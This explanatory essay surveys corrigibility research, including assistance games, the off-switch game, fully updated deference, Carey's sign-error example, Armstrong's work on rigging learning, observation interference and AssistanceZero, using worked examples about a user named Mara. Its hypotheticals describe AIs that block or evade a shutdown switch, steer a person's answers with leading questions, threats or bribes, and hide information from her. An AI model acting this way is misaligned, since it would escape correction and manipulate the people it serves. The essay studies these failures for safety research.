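Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues want to give the AI a reason to defer by leaving it unsure of its goal. In an assistance game, the AI and a person act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. The AI weights the possible goals by probability, as Dewey's value learner does, and uses the person's actions as evidence.

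*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the dispute over this idea, gives the example of a babysitting robot that takes the children to the park every Saturday. One week the park is on fire, and their mother bars the door and screams at the robot to stop. A robot whose goal is to take the children to the park would treat her as an obstacle, but one whose goal is to do what she wants would treat her screams as evidence that it had misunderstood what she wants.

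### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the question to a single decision. The AI has a plan and can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or tell the person the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose Mara's AI is thinking of accepting a job in another city on her behalf. It gives a probability of 0.6 that the move would be worth +10 to her and 0.4 that it would be worth −20. If Mara always decides correctly, the AI's options have these expected values:

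- Accept the job: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Tell Mara and wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because Mara stops the plan exactly when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the other two options if the person never makes mistakes. It is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the plan could be good or bad, even if it is 99 per cent sure the plan is good. The proof requires her choice to depend on what the plan is worth to her. If the switch went off at random, the AI would gain nothing by leaving it connected.

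But suppose Mara gives the wrong answer one time in ten, and the AI has become 95 per cent sure the job would suit her. Accepting it is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. Waiting for her answer is worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 20 = 8.45, so the AI accepts the job without asking.

In general, asking prevents some bad plans and also blocks some good ones. If p is the probability that the plan is good, e is Mara's error rate, G is the possible gain and L the possible loss, then asking beats acting when

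(1 − p) × (1 − e) × L > p × e × G

Here the left side is 0.9 and the right side is 0.95. The AI would have asked if Mara erred less than about 9.5 per cent of the time, or if the wrong job could have cost her 200 instead of 20. When it was only 60 per cent sure, it would have asked as long as she erred less than about 43 per cent of the time.

An AI is sometimes right to ignore the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. They also proved that an AI that is certain what a person wants will defer to her only if she never makes mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs the AI has and any pattern of human error, and finds that the AI's choice depends on only five statistics.

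But the AI does this arithmetic with its own estimate of p, which comes from the value model whose errors the switch is supposed to guard against. Designers can't solve this by making the AI doubt everything, because an AI with no information about what Mara wants can't tell which plans to suggest. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the AI was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra doubt made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

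### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the AI can learn about the plan only by letting Mara decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. An AI with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

Yudkowsky and MIRI base an objection on this possibility, which they call the problem of fully updated deference. If the AI is 60 per cent sure about the job and Mara errs one time in ten, waiting for her answer is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 4.6. But if the AI could find out for certain by reading ten years of her letters, it would expect 0.6 × 10 = 6 from blocking the switch, reading the letters and then deciding. It can work this out while it is still unsure, so its uncertainty doesn't make it accept shutdown now.

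This may not matter much if the AI's value model is complete. A complete model would include Mara's wish to control her own life, so a job that the AI accepted without asking would score lower than the same job if she accepted it herself. The AI would then keep asking because she likes to be asked, even when it could predict her answer.

The problem is much worse if the AI's candidate utility functions include only comfort and friendship. When Mara switches it off for accepting the job, it concludes that she must have wanted to stay near her friends. When she complains that it has turned down a job without asking, it raises the probability of comfort again. Her complaints only shift probability between two wrong answers. Once the AI has all the evidence it expects to get, it may treat any further complaint as one of her mistakes.

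*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People argue that it should let them switch it off, because they know their favourite colour and it doesn't. The AI asks what the colour is, they say red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips. It was uncertain about what people wanted, but it needed information from them only once.

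### Russell's replies

The same essay quotes an exchange with Yudkowsky in which Russell said that the objection assumes an AI that is completely certain of a very bad utility function. He said this could happen only if its designers had initially given every better function zero probability. An AI that began with a wide enough range of candidate functions would, he argued, act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing.

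He also defended the original theorem, arguing that blocking the switch to keep observing is itself an action, so the AI should ask about that too unless it already knows the answer. If observing is certain to be harmless, nobody has a reason to stop it. If it uses scarce resources or blocks a railway line, people might object, and the AI has a reason to find out whether they do.

Russell added that a small error would be tolerable. If the AI's final utility function gave people at least 99.9 per cent of what they would get under the true one, they would probably still do much better than they could without help. This is surely right, but it measures the error by its results. The AI that kept Mara on the phone for the rest of her life had a value model that was only slightly wrong. Russell's reply depends on a learning method that guarantees good results, and getting the value model nearly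 right may not be enough.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops looking for evidence about human values when it no longer expects to find any worth the effort of gathering, which can happen long before it is certain what those values are. It then acts on the average of the candidate values it hasn't ruled out. He expects this average to be disastrously far from human values under any learning rule that anyone can now write down. Nobody would need to switch off an AI built with a perfect rule, but an AI built with a flawed one wouldn't let anyone fix the flaw.

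Russell thought this understated the progress. Someone who can't work out the square root of a trillion-digit number in their head can still write a program that finds it, and a method for learning human values could be much easier to write than the values themselves. Yudkowsky agreed that such a method would almost certainly be simpler, but did not agree that anyone had one. The essay concludes that the disagreement depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. The earlier results on inferring values from behaviour suggest that it could, because an AI with the wrong theory of a person's mistakes becomes more confident as it gets more data.

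### A faulty AI and its off switch

An AI can also ignore the switch while it is still learning, if the formula that turns its uncertain beliefs into scores contains an error. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) works through such a case. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for an assistance game.) In a version with Mara, the AI can book her a quiet weekend worth 1, or a sailing trip worth 2 if she likes the sea and −50 if it terrifies her. The AI knows that the two possibilities are equally likely, but one copy of the AI in ten has a sign error and scores the terrifying trip as +54.

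The faulty copy chooses sailing in both cases, since 2 and 54 are both more than 1. Even if it correctly learns that Mara is terrified, that only raises the value it assigns to sailing to 54. If she tells it to shut down before the boat leaves, it carries on, because it assigns stopping a value of 0. There is a 5 per cent chance that the AI is faulty and Mara is terrified, which contributes 0.05 × (−50) = −2.5 to the expected value. Since she can never gain more than 2, the AI does her more harm than good on average, whatever instructions she gives.

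Carey then makes the AI obey the shutdown command without consulting its value model. Mara can now ask for the quiet weekend and press the switch if the AI heads for the harbour. She gets 1 from the nine sound copies and 0 from the faulty one, an average of 0.9. But if the faulty copy can reach the boat without giving Mara a chance to press the switch, it will, and the expected value is negative again.

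Two obvious repairs also have problems. Designers could give the AI a large reward for shutting down, but then even the sound copies would shut down whenever they could. Or they could use Armstrong's idea of indifference, which compensates the AI for exactly what it loses by stopping. In Carey's version, the AI does not avoid the switch if doing so would leave it slightly worse off, but does avoid it if it would gain anything, such as spare parts from dismantling the switch.

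The theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumes that the AI draws correct conclusions about the person's values from its evidence, so these failures don't contradict it. Carey objects that people want an off switch precisely for when that assumption fails. One proposal he discusses would have the AI follow orders for a trial period, then check how well its value model had predicted them. He replies that a system that can detect only some kinds of error will still resist correction when it has an error it can't detect.

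*Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which an assistance-game AI is certain to respect a request to shut down. Among other things, the person must never ask for shutdown when it isn't needed, and the AI must know everything the person has observed. Mara could easily break the first condition by losing her temper. The second fails when her friend knocks on the door, because she has then observed something the AI hasn't.

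### Steering the answer

An AI that always follows Mara's answers may still try to influence them. Armstrong lists several ways to do this besides waiting until she is tired. The AI could ask one person instead of another, use ambiguous words, or choose hypothetical cases that tend to produce a particular answer. In extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten her, or take over the channel and send itself the answers.

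He illustrates the motive with an agent that is unsure whether it is right to bake cakes or to kill people, and gives each a probability of 0.5. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. If it asks, there is an even chance that it will learn cake is right and bake one, or learn death is right and kill three people. Its current values give cakes and deaths equal weight, so it scores the first outcome 0.5 and the second 1.5, an average of 1. If it doesn't ask, it kills three people and scores 1.5, so it doesn't ask. Its mistake is to judge its later actions by its current values.

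Correcting that mistake isn't enough. Suppose the agent judges its later actions by its later values, but knows that the answer will be "cake". Asking leads to one cake, worth 1, while staying ignorant still leads to three deaths, worth 1.5. Armstrong's remedy is a rule he calls "conservation of expected ethics":

expected probability that U is correct, after any action = present probability that U is correct

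If the AI already knows what Mara will say tomorrow, it must count that answer today. A question may move a probability from 0.5 to 0 or 1, but only if the AI thinks both outcomes are equally likely. Armstrong found that the rule must also hold given any particular fact. Otherwise, an agent that expects to hear "the right goal is whichever is harder" will avoid hearing it, even though hearing it wouldn't change the average probability of either goal. He didn't know how to build an agent that obeys the full rule.

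*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) also distinguishes between rigging a learning process and influencing it. A process is riggable if the AI can push it towards a goal the AI prefers, as Mara's AI did when it waited until late evening to ask about comfort. A process is uninfluenceable if its result depends only on facts outside the AI's control. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the AI can still affect the result of some unriggable ones.

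For example, suppose Mara will decide by Friday whether she wants a restful weekend or a sociable one, and she is equally likely to choose either. A booking that matches her choice is worth 0.8 if made today and 0.7 if made on Friday. The AI knows that she tends to go along with leading questions, so it tosses a coin today to decide whether to ask "Wouldn't you like a rest?" or "Wouldn't you like some company?" If the learning rule counts whatever she says as correct, the AI can book today and score 0.8 instead of 0.7. Each answer still has a one-half chance, so the AI hasn't rigged the process in favour of either. But the coin now determines her answer, and half the time it will differ from the one she would have reached herself.

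An uninfluenceable rule would discount an answer the AI had produced with a leading question, just as it would discount one Mara gave when tired, so the coin wouldn't help. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* proves that if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process is equivalent, on average, to an uninfluenceable one. To use such a rule, the designers would have to say how Mara's answers depend on the question, which again requires a theory of human error.

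### When the person sees only part of the situation

The original off-switch game assumes that Mara understands what she is approving. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) analyses cases in which she and the AI each know things the other doesn't. The AI always has a reason to defer if Mara knows everything it knows, but it has none if it knows everything she knows. Telling Mara more can even make the AI defer less.

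For example, suppose the AI has found a weekend trip, either by boat or by train, but can only ask Mara "Shall I book it?" without saying which. Mara is equally likely to be ill, well in calm weather, or well in a storm.

| Trip | Mara is ill | Well, calm weather | Well, stormy weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | −10 | 10 | −6 |
| Train | −2 | 5 | 5 |

At first, Mara knows only whether she is well. If she is, the trip is good on average, so she says yes. The AI asks about both kinds of trip. For a train trip, asking is worth (0 + 5 + 5) ÷ 3 = 3.3, compared with (−2 + 5 + 5) ÷ 3 = 2.7 for booking without asking.

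Suppose she also checks the weather forecast. In a storm she says no, because a boat would leave her 6 worse off and a train only 5 better off. Asking about a train is now worth 5 ÷ 3 = 1.7, so the AI books trains without asking. This is better for her on average, but she has less control than before she looked at the forecast. Most of the trouble arises because the AI can't say what it knows, and an assistant that could say "by train" would avoid it. But a powerful AI's reasons for a plan might be much harder to explain.

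The AI may also have an incentive to control what Mara sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies games in which neither player sees everything. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, that paper found that an assistant can have an incentive to tamper with the person's observations even when both players want the same thing. If the AI knows that a terrible hotel review is fake and expects Mara to believe it, hiding the review will get her a better weekend. But an AI with a flawed value model would have the same reason to hide a true review.

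### AssistanceZero

For years, researchers studied assistance games only in tiny worlds with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tried one with more than 10^400. In their version of the video game *Minecraft*, an AI tries to help a person build a house from a blueprint that the AI can't see. The two share a score, gaining a point for every block correctly placed or removed and losing one for every mistake.

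A standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing, because its early guesses about an unknown house were usually wrong and lowered its score. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore separated predicting the house from choosing actions. Their program, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by searching through possible moves. One part of a neural network predicts which block belongs in each place, another predicts what the person will do next, and the program uses both predictions to search for helpful actions.

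Training the assistant required a simulated person. Simulations that assumed people make almost no mistakes when building were bad at predicting what real players did, and they produced the worst assistants. The best simulations combined imitation of real players with some planning. They learned from only 18 sessions with five people.

With a simulated partner, AssistanceZero built about 26 per cent of the house and reduced the partner's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3 per cent and reduced the partner's actions by only four. Sixteen real people then built houses with each assistant and with the expert. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitation-trained assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone.

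The program also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. This is what the theory predicts, and it happened with real people in a fairly complex task. But each player had a blueprint as a definite goal, and the program had trained on houses of the same kind. The experiment didn't test what happens when the person wants something outside the set of goals the program considers. The program also had no off switch, so the experiment didn't test whether it would preserve one.

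Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another model that could see the task would judge the result. The assistant would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user, and it would have a reason to ask questions. It could still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Keeping obedience separate

Researchers call an AI corrigible if it accepts correction. In the 2015 paper that set out the problem, Soares and colleagues wanted such an AI to shut down on command, to do nothing to cause or prevent the command, and to make sure that any AI it builds also obeys. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes three ways to get an AI to accept shutdown. Designers can make it uncertain of its goal, as in an assistance game, make it indifferent to shutdown, or make it act as if shutdown will never happen.

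*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that an AI's obedience should not have to come from the same calculation as its other goals. It proves that no single reward can make an AI meet all the 2015 criteria in every environment of a broad class, in which the AI can be shut down or can tamper with its own reward. It proposes giving the AI several separate rewards in strict order of priority. The AI first rules out plans that do badly on safety, including any that interfere with the switch, and only then compares the remaining plans on how well they do the task, so no improvement to Mara's weekend can make up for disabling the switch.

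The job offer shows the risk of each design. Each AI's value model gives a 95 per cent chance that the job would suit Mara. The assistance-game AI acts on this estimate, while the obedient AI always asks her and does what she says.

| How often Mara errs | Real chance that the job suits her | AI acts on its value model | AI asks and obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | 95% (value model right) | 8.5 | 8.45 |
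| 1 time in 10 | 50% (value model wrong) | −5 | 3.5 |
| 4 times in 10 | 95% (value model right) | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| 4 times in 10 | 50% (value model wrong) | −5 | −1 |

If Mara errs one time in ten, obedience leaves her 0.05 worse off when the value model is right and 8.5 better off when it is wrong. Obedience is worthwhile if the model is this badly wrong in more than about one in 170 decisions. If she errs four times in ten, that threshold rises to about 44 per cent of decisions. The case for obedience is therefore strong on questions Mara judges well, such as where to live and whom to see, and weaker on those she judges poorly, such as the dose of an unfamiliar medicine.

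These figures leave out some drawbacks of both AIs. The obedient AI has to interrupt Mara, and it will stop when she shouts at it in a temper, even halfway through something urgent. Because it gives strict priority to keeping the switch working, it would choose a plan with a 99.99 per cent probability of doing so over one with 99.98 per cent, however much worse the first plan was for her, unless the designers told it to ignore such small differences. The assistance-game AI avoids these problems when its value model is right, but its good behaviour depends on the accuracy of the whole model.

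Obedience depends on a much smaller definition, which is easier to check. Someone still has to define what counts as a command from Mara and what counts as interfering with her decision. If the definition covers only the switch, the AI is free to ask leading questions. Mara also has to notice that something is wrong. In the example where the AI traded away her control over her own life, losing the first unit made so little difference to her that she might have agreed to it.

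Designers could combine the two approaches by letting the AI learn Mara's values to suggest plans, while a separate rule makes it wait for her permission. An error in the value model would then produce bad suggestions, which she could refuse. But if the AI's score also depends on how many suggestions she accepts, it has a reason to look for the ones that are hardest to refuse. These might include suggestions that use her brother's jokes, which the real Mara likes as much as the modelled one does.
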